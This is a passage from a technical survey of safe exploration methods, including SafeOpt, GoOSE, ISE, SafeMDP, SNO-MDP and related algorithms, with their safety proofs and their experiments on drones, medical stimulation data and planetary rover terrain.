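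$$g(x')\ \ge\ g(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ l_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h.$$

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz condition, the second from the induction result, and the third from the certification rule. SafeOpt measures only options in $S_t$, so every trial is safe.

A similar induction shows that the certified set never shrinks. If $x$ certified $x'$ in one round, it can do so again in the next, because $l_t(x)$ has not fallen.

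The safety proof holds whichever certified option the algorithm measures, so later researchers could replace the rule for choosing measurements and keep the same safety argument.

### How far the set grows

Suppose the options lie on a line, with $h=0$ and $L=1$. The seed is $x=0$, and readings there give the interval $[0.8, 1.2]$. Since $g$ can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, everything up to $x=0.8$ is safe. The agent then measures at the new right-hand edge and repeats the process:

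| Option measured | Interval for $g$ | Certified up to | Would be certified up to if $g$ were at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.8, 1.2] | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | [0.4, 0.6] | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | [0.1, 0.3] | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The last column shows why all three options count as potential expanders when the agent has just measured them. At $x=1.2$, for example, more readings might raise the lower bound from 0.1 towards 0.3, which would certify options beyond 1.3.

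Each step extends the set by the certified margin, $l_t(x)-h$, divided by $L$, so the steps get shorter as the margin shrinks. Suppose that $L=1$, $h=0$, and every interval has a half-width of 0.1, and that $g$ falls in a straight line from 0.2 at $x=1.2$ to 0 at $x=1.5$. A measurement at 1.3, where $g$ is 0.133, adds only 0.033 to the set, and the next adds 0.011. The set never grows past 1.35, where $g$ equals the half-width, although everything up to 1.5 is safe. Reducing the half-width to 0.01 would move the limit to 1.485, but it would take roughly 100 times as many readings at each option, because the error falls with the square root of their number.

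Now suppose $g$ is negative between 1.5 and 2 and then rises to a high peak at $x=4$. SafeOpt never finds the peak, even with a perfect sensor. To certify an option beyond the gap, it would need a certified $x$ whose margin covered the whole distance to that option. The same margin would certify every point in between, including the unsafe ones, which is impossible if $L$ and the intervals are correct. An agent can get past such a gap only with another safeguard, such as the backup controller in the later algorithm GoSafe.

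### The safely reachable optimum

SafeOpt's convergence theorem therefore can't promise the best safe option overall. To define a realistic target, Sui and colleagues consider what an agent could certify if it knew $g$ to within an error $\varepsilon$ everywhere in its current set $S$. In one step it could extend the set to

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\left\{x : g(x')-\varepsilon-L\,d(x',x)\ge h\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\right\}.$$

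Repeating this from the seed until nothing more qualifies gives the safely reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. In the straight-line example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the set's right-hand edge is at 1.35. The agent can't compute this set because its definition uses the true $g$, but the set is a standard for judging the algorithm.

The theorem assumes that the safe seed, the Lipschitz constant, the norm bound and the noise limit are all correct, and uses the Srinivas multiplier from the previous section. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe, and from round $t^*$ onwards the option with the highest lower bound satisfies

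$$g(\hat x_t)\ \ge\ \max_{x\in\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)} g(x)-\varepsilon.$$

Here $t^*$ is the smallest positive whole number for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{8\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\right)}{\varepsilon^2\ln(1+1/\lambda)}.$$

The main idea of the proof is that the safe set must grow once the intervals are narrow. Suppose that every potential expander has an interval narrower than $\varepsilon$, but some option in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is still uncertified. Then there is an uncertified $x'$ and a certified $x$ with $g(x)-\varepsilon-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$. Since $u_t(x)\ge g(x)$, the option $x$ is a potential expander, so its interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$ and its lower bound is above $g(x)-\varepsilon$. This certifies $x'$ in the next round. Each expansion adds at least one option, so there are at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ expansions, and the information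 gain $\gamma_t$ limits how many readings the agent needs between them.

The resulting bound is very loose. With the values from the previous section's table (including $\gamma=20$ and $\lambda=0.01$), 100 reachable options and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $t^*$ exceeds a trillion. The theorem guarantees that the search eventually succeeds, but it does not help in planning an experiment. In practice, the agent can stop when the widest interval among the potential maximisers and expanders is at most $\varepsilon$, since the accuracy guarantee already holds at that point.

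### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

The designer rarely knows $L$. Sui and colleagues noted that the GP interval can certify an option directly, because $x'$ is safe if $l_t(x')\ge h$, whatever its distance from other options. They proved a version of the theorem that allows both rules, with the size of the whole domain in place of $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$, and remarked that one could use the intervals alone in practice.

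Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) did this to tune a drone in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. Their version needs a new definition of a potential expander because the old one uses $L$. To test a certified option $x$, the algorithm adds an imaginary, noise-free reading equal to $u_t(x)$ to its data and recomputes the GP. If this raises the lower bound of some uncertified option above the threshold, $x$ is a potential expander. Testing every option would be slow, so the algorithm tests them in order of decreasing uncertainty and stops at the first potential expander.

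This removes one number the designer has to choose, but the method still assumes that $g$ is smooth, now entirely through the kernel and $\beta_t$. The drone version also doesn't intersect its intervals, so an unlucky reading can remove an option from the certified set. With common kernels, it still usually can't reach a separate safe region, because the intervals are narrow only near past measurements.

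In a separate paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to several constraints, such as limits on a robot's state and on its control inputs. Each constraint has its own function, so the reward no longer has to be the same function as the safety measure. An option is certified only if all its lower bounds are above their thresholds. The functions can share one GP if the designer adds the function's index as an input, and a single confidence statement then covers all of them.

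A wrong value of $L$ can also slow exploration. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) shows this with $g(x)=e^{-x}+0.05$ and the threshold $h=0$, where $g$ is safe everywhere but gets close to the threshold on the right. When $L$ was too large, the algorithm ran out of potential expanders as its estimates approached the threshold. When $L$ was too small, nearly every option counted as an expander, and the algorithm wasted readings on the left, where $g$ was obviously safe. The algorithm in this test used GP intervals to decide which options were safe, so the wrong $L$ affected only the speed. In the original SafeOpt, an $L$ that is too small also invalidates the safety proof.

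### Choosing more useful measurements

SafeOpt alternates between expanding its safe set and looking for the best option, depending on which interval is widest. According to Bottero and colleagues, StageOpt (Sui, Zhuang, Burdick and Yue, 2018) first expands the safe set as far as possible with SafeOpt's exploration rule, then optimises within it.

Both algorithms may take many readings of options that are irrelevant to the goal. In the one-dimensional example, the best option might be at $x=-0.5$, which the seed's first interval already certifies, but StageOpt would still push the right-hand edge of the safe set towards 1.5. GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), introduced in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019), avoids this. It is added to an ordinary optimiser that takes no account of safety.

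The optimiser suggests an option. If that option is already certified, the agent tries it at once. Otherwise, GoOSE takes safety readings at certified options that could help certify the suggestion. It continues until the suggestion is certified or even the upper bounds, less a tolerance $\varepsilon$, can't connect it to the certified set. In the second case, GoOSE removes the suggestion and the optimiser makes another. A priority rule determines which uncertified options GoOSE tries to certify first, such as those on the shortest path to the suggestion.

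GoOSE also applies the certification rule repeatedly within a round. If each option in a chain of $m$ certifies the next, GoOSE certifies the whole chain in one round, whereas a rule that takes one step per round needs $m-1$ rounds. The safety guarantee and the worst-case bound on the number of readings hold for any priority rule. In simulations with 40 one-dimensional and 10 two-dimensional functions drawn from a GP, GoOSE approached the best reachable option faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The difference was larger in two dimensions, where the safe set's boundary is longer and more of that boundary is irrelevant to the goal.

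Bottero and colleagues changed the measure of usefulness instead. SafeOpt prefers wide intervals, but a wide interval matters for expansion only if narrowing it would help settle whether some other option is safe. For any option $z$, let $p_t(z)$ be the probability under the GP that $z$ is unsafe. The uncertainty about its safety is the *entropy*

$$H_t(z)=-p_t(z)\ln p_t(z)-(1-p_t(z))\ln(1-p_t(z)).$$

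This is largest, about 0.69, when safe and unsafe are equally likely. It drops to 0.11 when the posterior mean is two standard deviations above the threshold. The algorithm, called ISE, measures the certified option that solves

$$\max_{x\in S_t}\ \max_{z}\ \left(H_t(z)-\mathbb{E}_y\left[H_{t+1}(z)\mid \text{reading } y \text{ at } x\right]\right).$$

ISE therefore looks for the pair $(x, z)$ for which one reading at $x$ is expected to reduce uncertainty about $z$ the most. This expected reduction has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close bell-shaped approximation that gives one. ISE needs neither $L$ nor a finite grid of options, but each choice requires searching twice as many dimensions as the problem has.

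ISE also accounts for the noise at each option, since a noisier reading reduces uncertainty less. In one simulation, the noise variance was 0.05 in one half of the domain and 0.5 in the other, and each half had an equally good optimum. ISE found better safe options than the SafeOpt-style methods in the same number of rounds, because their selection rule ignores the difference in noise.

The convergence theory for ISE was at first weaker than SafeOpt's. The 2022 theorem shows that if the certified set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually goes to zero, but it doesn't state how far the set will have grown. That is hard to specify without $L$, because what a GP certifies depends on the readings it happened to receive. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) solved the problem for finite domains with a new definition of the reachable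 set. An option is reachable in one step if it would be certified by every GP whose intervals contain the true function and have a half-width of at most $\varepsilon$ on the current set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ISE eventually certifies everything that such steps can reach from the seed.

The 2024 algorithm, ISE-BO, also searches for the best option. It scores each certified option by how much a reading there would reveal about either safety elsewhere or the highest achievable reward, whichever is larger. This works best when the reward and safety functions have similar scales. In simulations with separate functions for reward and safety, an algorithm that used only the reward part of this score performed very poorly. The edge of the certified set was usually irrelevant to finding the highest reward, so the algorithm's scores, like Safe-UCB's, did little to encourage exploration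 there.

### Limiting the reward lost during learning

The SafeOpt theorem concerns the option the agent finally identifies. It does not limit how poor the safe options tried before then can be. If each trial has real consequences, such as a session of ineffective treatment, the *regret* matters more. Regret is the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with always using the best safe option.

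Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) prove what they describe as the first regret bounds for this problem that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. They assume that the reward function $f$ and a separate safety function $g$ are both drawn from known GPs. Their algorithm tries seed options at random for the first $T'$ rounds. After that, it always chooses the option with the highest upper bound on $f$ among those with $l_t(x)\ge h$.

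The total regret after $T$ rounds splits accordingly:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\left(f(x^*)-f(x_t)\right)+\sum_{t=T'+1}^{T}\left(f(x^*)-f(x_t)\right).$$

The initial rounds can each lose a fixed amount at most, so the first sum grows in proportion to $T'$. The standard analysis of GP-UCB, the algorithm without safety constraints from the previous section, covers the second sum, provided that the best option $x^*$ is already certified. For this reason Amani and colleagues compare the agent only with options that have some margin, $g(x)\ge h+\varepsilon$. The lower bound at $x^*$ can be at most $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x^*)$ below the true value, so $x^*$ is certainly certified once

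$$2\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x^*)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\sigma_{t-1}$ is the uncertainty about $g$.

This condition is demanding because the agent must become sure about $x^*$ using only readings from the seed. That is feasible if $g$ is linear and the seed contains enough different options. But with a squared exponential kernel and a single seed option two length scales away from $x^*$, the agent learns almost nothing about $x^*$, no matter how often it measures the seed. SafeOpt avoids this difficulty by expanding step by step. However, its benchmark includes only options that the agent can reach from the seed, while Amani and colleagues include every option with enough margin.

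### Experiments and the intervals they used

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations, using a public collection of ratings by 943 people for 1,682 films. They described each film by 20 features learned from some users' ratings, and modelled a new user's ratings with a linear kernel on those features. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user's rating was below the average of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, and each run lasted 300 rounds.

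SafeOpt and Safe-UCB made unsafe recommendations "only very rarely", while GP-UCB made them much sooner. One user's seed movie was *Return of the Jedi*, which they had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four suggestions were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it.

The medical test used records of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. Each option was an electrode configuration, described by four numbers for the positions of the cathode and anode, and $g$ was the resulting activity in the leg muscles. Sui and colleagues fitted their kernel to 351 stimulations with 126 configurations. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB again explored a large part of the reachable set, and GP-UCB soon chose unsafe configurations. These results are weaker evidence for the theorem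 than they may appear, because the paper reports violations only in words and charts and doesn't state which multiplier $\beta$ the experiments used. The algorithm also used a kernel fitted to data from many configurations, and a physician would not have such data for the first patient.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then applied their version to a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the controller for horizontal position, choosing from a grid of 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. In each trial the drone had to move by one metre, and its performance over five seconds was the reading. They also used performance as the safety function, reasoning that an unstable controller would score much worse than a stable one. The seed was a stable but poor controller. They point out that the threshold can't equal the seed's performance,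 because the seed would then have no margin from which to certify its neighbours.

The algorithm made 30 evaluations, none of which fell below the threshold, and found a controller with a fast, smooth response. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues used $\beta=2$ without deriving it from a norm bound. Even if $g$ were a draw from the GP, the lower bound at a given option would be too high about 2.3% of the time. Thirty trials are also too few to establish a low failure rate. If the trials were independent, a true rate of almost 10% would still produce no failures in one experiment out of 20. Berkenkamp and colleagues did choose a short length scale, 0.05 on a grid 0.7 wide, which makes the algorithm cautious about options far from its data.

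Later simulations also used fixed multipliers. The GoOSE experiments used $\beta=3$ and certified options with GP intervals, although the theorem uses a larger multiplier and a Lipschitz rule. Bottero and colleagues used $\beta=2$ in 2022 and acknowledged that this choice aims for safety in each round separately, not over the whole run.

Their results show how much safety depends on the GP model. On 100 functions drawn from the same GP that the algorithms used, between 0.01% and 0.05% of evaluations were unsafe on average. They then tuned a three-parameter controller for a simulated cart that balances a pole, where a trial was unsafe if the pole tilted by more than 0.28 radians. Averaged over 100 runs, 5.5% of trials were unsafe with ISE and 5.0% with StageOpt. The two algorithms choose their measurements differently, but in these tests they certified options with the same GP intervals. The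 fixed multiplier was too small for this function, the kernel was unsuitable, or both.

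## Exploring states that must be reached and left safely

SafeOpt can next measure any option it has certified as safe, but a rover has to drive to its next measurement, and a safe location may have no safe route to or from it.

The map below gives the heights in metres of eight squares, each 1 metre wide. The slope limit is 25°, so the rover can climb at most 0.47 metres in one move. Any descent counts as safe.

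| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| **B** | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Suppose the rover starts in row A. It can safely drive down into B2, but the lowest climb out of B2 is 0.6 metres, so it can never leave. The climb from B3 back to A3 is also 0.6 metres, but the rover can leave B3 through B4 and A4, where no climb is more than 0.3 metres.

Traps like B2 exist only if some moves can't be safely reversed, because otherwise the rover could always retrace its path.

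### Ergodicity

An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Most exploration algorithms with performance guarantees assume this, because the agent can then recover from any mistake. The assumption is false for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter can't resume flying after it crashes.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned ergodicity into a definition of safety. Imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is safe at level $q$ if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent back to its home state $s_0$ with high enough probability:

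$$\Pr\left[\text{the agent gets from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0\right]\ge q.$$

The probability covers both chance in the agent's movements and its uncertainty about the environment.

This definition applies to policies because, when moves have random outcomes, we may not be able to call a single state or action safe. Suppose an action strands the agent 10% of the time. If a policy uses it once, the agent gets home with probability 0.9, which meets a safety level of 0.8, but if the policy uses it ten times, that probability falls to about 0.35.

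The definition also requires a single return policy that works given what the agent knows. Suppose a crater has two exits, and the rover doesn't know which one leads to a place it can't leave. A way home certainly exists, but the rover would find it only half the time.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy is safe at a given level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Their algorithm therefore checks a stricter condition, which replaces the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty. The algorithm first finds the best policy for returning, then the most informative exploration policy that meets the condition. In their grid experiments, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary, so the algorithm was more cautious than the definition of safety requires.

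The safe algorithm was tested on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5° and descend slopes of up to 45°. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and the score was how much the rover reduced the entropy of its height model. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The safe algorithm scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. At level 1 it could not explore at all. Using the average transition probabilities without the penalty did as badly as ignoring safety.

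In this test, the safety requirement increased exploration because a stranded rover cannot explore further. But the algorithm replans after every step and resets its home state to the current state, so the 98% safety level applies to each plan, not the whole run. The algorithm also took about 6 seconds per step at that level, on a grid of only 5,000 squares.

### SafeMDP

SafeMDP, by Turchetta and colleagues, avoids most of this computation by assuming that the transition function $f$ is deterministic and known, so finding a way back is an ordinary path search. Only the safety function $g$ is uncertain, and the algorithm bounds it with the same intersected GP intervals as SafeOpt.

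In the first of each round's four steps, the algorithm applies SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule, starting from the last certified safe set $\hat S_{t-1}$. The states that pass form the set $S_t$.

Next, it keeps only the states that the agent can enter in one move from $\hat S_{t-1}$.

It then removes every state without a safe way back. To find these, it works backwards from $\hat S_{t-1}$. It marks each state in $S_t$ that has an action leading into $\hat S_{t-1}$, then each state in $S_t$ with an action leading to a marked state, and so on until nothing changes. If $\bar R^{\text{ret}}$ denotes the result of this search and $R^{\text{reach}}$ the states within one move, the new certified safe set is

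$$\hat S_t=S_t\cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1}).$$

Finally, the algorithm picks the potential expander with the widest interval. The agent drives there by the shortest safe path and takes a reading.

On the map above, safety depends on the move as well as the square, so Turchetta and colleagues add an intermediate state for every move and attach $g$ to that state. Suppose the rover's seed is A1, A2 and A3, and it already has enough data to judge every move on the map. It can enter B1, B2, B3 and A4 in one move. B1 and A4 join the certified set because the rover can return directly from them. B3 also joins because every move on its longer route back passes the safety test, even though B4, which is on that route, is not yet in the set. B2 has no safe exit, so the rover never enters it. B4 joins the set in the next round.

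If the climb from B4 to A4 might still be unsafe, the algorithm would have to exclude B3 as well, because it must be confident that the whole route home is safe before the agent takes the first step.

The induction that proved SafeOpt safe also shows that every state in $S_t$ is safe. SafeMDP also requires a proof that the agent can always travel safely between any two certified states. From any state in $\hat S_t$ there is a safe path to $\hat S_{t-1}$, from there to $\hat S_{t-2}$, and eventually to the seed. Safe paths also lead from the seed to every certified state. To connect a path into the seed with a path out of it, the agent must be able to travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed. A seed consisting of a single state where the agent can stay put meets this condition. The proof also depends on old paths staying certified, which they do because the lower bounds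 never fall.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that if the algorithm uses the Srinivas multiplier and $L$, the norm bound and the noise limit are all correct, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent never enters an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, the certified set also contains everything the agent could certify, reach and leave if it knew $g$ to within $\varepsilon$. The bound on the number of measurements has almost the same form as SafeOpt's, so it is just as loose. The bound also doesn't count the moves between measurements, and a rule that always picks the state with the widest interval can send the rover back and forth across its territory.

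### Testing each condition on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP and four alternatives on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. They ran each method for 525 iterations, or until its first unsafe action.

SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Three of the four alternatives each left out one part of the algorithm. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Without the preference for expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the reachable area. The fourth alternative, random exploration, ended in an unsafe action.

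The experiment shows that the conditions have different roles, but it doesn't test the theorem. The rover certified moves with the GP intervals directly and used $L$ only to pick expanders. Turchetta and colleagues also fixed $\beta_t$ at 2. In their notation the half-width is $\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t$, so taken literally this means about 1.4 standard deviations. They acknowledge that they chose this value for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the GP's parameters to get both safety and good coverage, which a rover on unfamiliar ground would have no chance to do.

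### Adding a reward

SafeMDP maps the safe area without considering the rewards in it. SNO-MDP, by Wachi and Sui, first explores safety much as SafeMDP does, then maximises reward inside the certified set. It fits a second GP to noisy reward readings. In the second phase, the agent plans as if each certified state's reward were at the top of its confidence interval. If the observed reward is lower, the interval shrinks and the agent replans with the lower upper bound.

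Exploring every reachable state first can waste much of a mission. Wachi and Sui's early-stopping rule, ES², ends the first phase once further exploration could not increase the reward. The *pessimistic* set is the certified safe set, built with lower bounds. The *optimistic* set is built the same way with upper bounds, so it contains states that the agent might still be able to certify. In each round, the algorithm solves a hypothetical planning problem on the optimistic set, in which certified states give the lowest reward consistent with the data and all other states give the highest. If the best plan from every certified state stays inside the certified set, the agent stops exploring. This happens, for example, if every certified state gives a reward of at least 5 per step and no other state could give more than 4.

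In practice ES² is slow to stop because it treats every state in the optimistic set as safe. A variant, P-ES², weighs each state by the GP's probability that it is safe. Neither rule affects safety, since the agent stays in the certified set under both, but there is no proof that P-ES² achieves a near-optimal final reward.

For SNO-MDP and ES² there is such a proof. Let $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ be the largest possible discounted reward, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With high probability, on all but a limited number of steps, the agent's policy falls short of the best policy by at most

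$$V_{\max}\left(\delta+\frac{\Sigma}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ measures the remaining uncertainty about rewards. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\Sigma=0.05$, the shortfall is at most 6 out of a possible 100. "Best" here means best within the safely reachable set.

Wachi and Sui take their confidence intervals from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem but multiply the standard deviation by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, whereas the theorem uses $\beta_t$. In the earlier example, the theorem requires a multiplier of 2.72, but their formula gives 2.17. The safety proof therefore needs wider intervals than the ones they published.

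The limit on the number of steps also includes the environment's *diameter*, which depends on the longest expected trip between any two states. If the environment has a trap that the agent cannot leave, some of those trips are impossible, so the diameter is infinite and the limit is useless. Measuring distances only within the certified set would avoid this.

### What the optimistic set rules out

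Wachi and Sui describe the states outside the optimistic set as unsafe with high probability. Whether that is true depends on how the set starts. Murali and colleagues, who use the same formula, start both sets from the safe seed. A new state $s$ can then join the optimistic set only if some $s'$ already in it satisfies

$$u_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

Suppose two neighbouring squares are 1 metre apart, $L=1$ per metre and $h=0$, and the rover knows that $g$ is exactly 0.5 in the first. The left-hand side is $-0.5$, so the second square can't join through the first. But the Lipschitz condition allows $g$ to be anything from $-0.5$ to $1.5$ there, so the square may well be safe. To prove it unsafe, the rover would need

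$$u_t(s')+L\,d(s,s')<h.$$

With this starting point, the agent cannot certify a state outside the optimistic set through the states it has considered so far. That is enough to decide when to stop exploring, because the near-optimality theorem compares the agent only with policies that stay in the safely reachable set. A designer who treated every excluded state as dangerous would misclassify some safe ones.

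Stopping early has another problem. The optimistic set grows by at most one move per round, so in the first rounds it can't include a valuable site ten moves away. The proof for ES² assumes that the set already contains every safely reachable state, so the algorithm should repeat the optimistic expansion until the set stops growing before it checks whether to stop.

### SNO-MDP on Mars

Wachi and Sui simulated a rover on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, with slopes above 25° treated as unsafe and a smooth, randomly generated reward. The table shows the reward each algorithm collected over the run, as a fraction of the total for an agent that knew the reward and safety functions in advance.

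| Algorithm | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier algorithm, pursues reward while it is still expanding its safe set. It scored higher than SNO-MDP run without early stopping, even though only SNO-MDP has a near-optimality proof. That proof excludes the initial steps, which the experiment counts. Early stopping raised SNO-MDP's score by about 60%. SafeMDP scored lowest, as expected, because it doesn't pursue reward.

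None of the algorithms took an unsafe action. But $\beta_t$ was fixed at 2, as in the SafeMDP test, so this result doesn't test the proved confidence intervals.

### A cheaper estimate

A standard GP update after $t$ readings involves a $t\times t$ matrix, and its cost grows with the cube of $t$. Ten times as many readings therefore need about a thousand times as much computation, a serious problem for a rover with a small onboard computer. CoLSafe-MDP, by Murali and colleagues, keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but replaces the GPs with the *Nadaraya–Watson estimator*, a weighted average of nearby readings:

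$$\hat g_t(s)=\frac{1}{\kappa_t(s)}\sum_{i=1}^t K\!\left(\frac{\|s-s_i\|}{b}\right)y_i,\qquad \kappa_t(s)=\sum_{i=1}^t K\!\left(\frac{\|s-s_i\|}{b}\right).$$

The *bandwidth* $b$, which Murali and colleagues write as $\lambda$, is the distance beyond which a reading's weight $K$ is zero. They use a box kernel, which gives every reading within the bandwidth a weight of 1, so $\hat g_t(s)$ is the average of those readings.

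With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all times for all $N$ states:

$$|\hat g_t(s)-g(s)|\le Lb+\frac{R\sqrt{1+\nu_t(s)}}{\kappa_t(s)}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{2N\sqrt{1+\nu_t(s)}}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $\nu_t(s)$ is the sum of the squared weights. With a box kernel, both $\kappa_t(s)$ and $\nu_t(s)$ equal the number of readings $n$ within the bandwidth. The noise term is then the time-uniform interval for repeated readings at one state, except that $2N$ replaces $N$ because the same bound also covers the reward. If no readings fall within the bandwidth, the interval is infinite.

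The new term, $Lb$, is the most that a reading taken at distance $b$ can differ from $g(s)$ without noise. These errors may all be in the same direction, so more data can't remove them. Murali and colleagues used $L=0.08$, $b=1$, $R=0.04$ and $\delta=0.05$. On a grid of 1,600 squares, these values give a half-width of 0.35 after one nearby reading, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never drops below $Lb=0.08$.

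In the Mars test, $g$ is minus the tangent of the slope, and the slope limit is 29°. A square can help certify its neighbours only if its estimated slope is below about 25.4°, however often the rover measures it. A smaller bandwidth would narrow this gap but leave fewer readings to average. The bias also weakens the reward guarantee, because the proven bound on the shortfall always exceeds $2Lb/(1-\gamma)$. With these values and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 16, compared with a maximum discounted return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

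In exchange, each update takes little computation. The algorithm stores three running totals for every state: $\kappa_t$, $\nu_t$ and the weighted sum of readings. A new reading changes the totals only for states within the bandwidth, so the computation per update does not grow with the number of earlier readings. This depends on having a finite list of states fixed in advance. Like SafeMDP and SNO-MDP, the algorithm also needs a known transition function to compute return paths. It needs a correct $L$ but no bound on the RKHS norm.

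Murali and colleagues compared it with SNO-MDP with ES² on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, about a sixth of which was unsafe:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time in the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

The saving in exploration time matches the theory's prediction, but the other comparisons are harder to interpret. Murali and colleagues conclude that CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many certified states as the baseline (1,979 against 674). The 1,979 can't be a count of different safe squares, because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 squares, of which about 1,330 were safe.

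They also changed the baseline's parameters because they couldn't reproduce its published results with the original ones. Among other changes, they set its safety GP's length scale to 1, whereas Wachi and Sui used 2 on random grids and 15 metres on Mars. With a shorter length scale, each reading gives less information about neighbouring squares, which may explain part of the baseline's small certified set and lower reward. The baseline's one violation occurred with a fixed $\beta_t$ of 4.1, so it doesn't contradict SNO-MDP's theorem.

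It is also unclear whether this test met the conditions of CoLSafe-MDP's theorem. Murali and colleagues used the same $L$ on Mars as on their random grids, and do not report how quickly the slope on the Martian map changes. On the random grids, neither algorithm violated the constraint, and both reached a similar reward. CoLSafe-MDP needed more readings there but less computing time, which suits a rover that can take measurements easily but has a slow processor.

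All four Mars studies use terrain from around 30° south and 202° east, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of ground.

### When safety changes over time

All the methods above assume that a path home that is safe now will stay safe. A solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole can't rely on this, because shadows move across the ground. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) adapts SafeMDP to a safety function $g(t,s)$ that depends on both time $t$ and state $s$.

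Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, uses a GP whose kernel relates both places and times, so an old reading counts for less than a recent one. It also has two Lipschitz constants, $L_s$ for distance and $L_t$ for time. To certify a state for the current step, it starts from a lower bound for the previous step and subtracts an allowance for each:

$$l_t(t-1,s')-L_s\,d(s,s')-L_t\ge h.$$

Certificates therefore expire. If $L_t$ is 0.01 per step and the lower bound at a state is 0.2 above the threshold, that reading can be used to certify the state as safe for only 20 steps.

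The return condition has to change too, because the previous safe set may no longer be safe, for example if it is now in shadow. The agent needs a move into a state that will be safe at the next step. But the next safe set depends on the one after it, so the agent can't compute it exactly. ST-SafeMDP conservatively substitutes the states it can already certify as safe two steps after the last reading, using the current data and subtracting $2L_t$ instead of $L_t$.

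The resulting guarantee is weaker than SafeMDP's. Wachi and colleagues prove that a state chosen from the certified set is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, but not that the set will always contain a state the agent can move to. The method checks only one move ahead, so the rover could follow a shrinking patch of light until no safe state remained. Wachi and colleagues also exclude hazards that appear suddenly between steps.

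One test of ST-SafeMDP used a square kilometre of lunar terrain near the south pole, divided into 10-metre squares, with brightness as the safety function. The simulated mission lasted about 15 days, or 200 steps. ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions and identified 24% of the safe states. A version that ignored changes over time took 17 unsafe actions and identified 21%, and 28% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe. On 100 randomly generated grids, ST-SafeMDP never failed, while the version that ignored changes over time failed on 36.

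Wachi and colleagues had only five images of the lunar area and filled in the other time steps by linear interpolation, so the light changed gradually everywhere. This made the test easier than a real mission, where the edge of a shadow can cross a square much faster. The guarantee would then hold only with a much larger $L_t$, which would also make every certificate expire sooner.

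## Unknown dynamics and backup controllers

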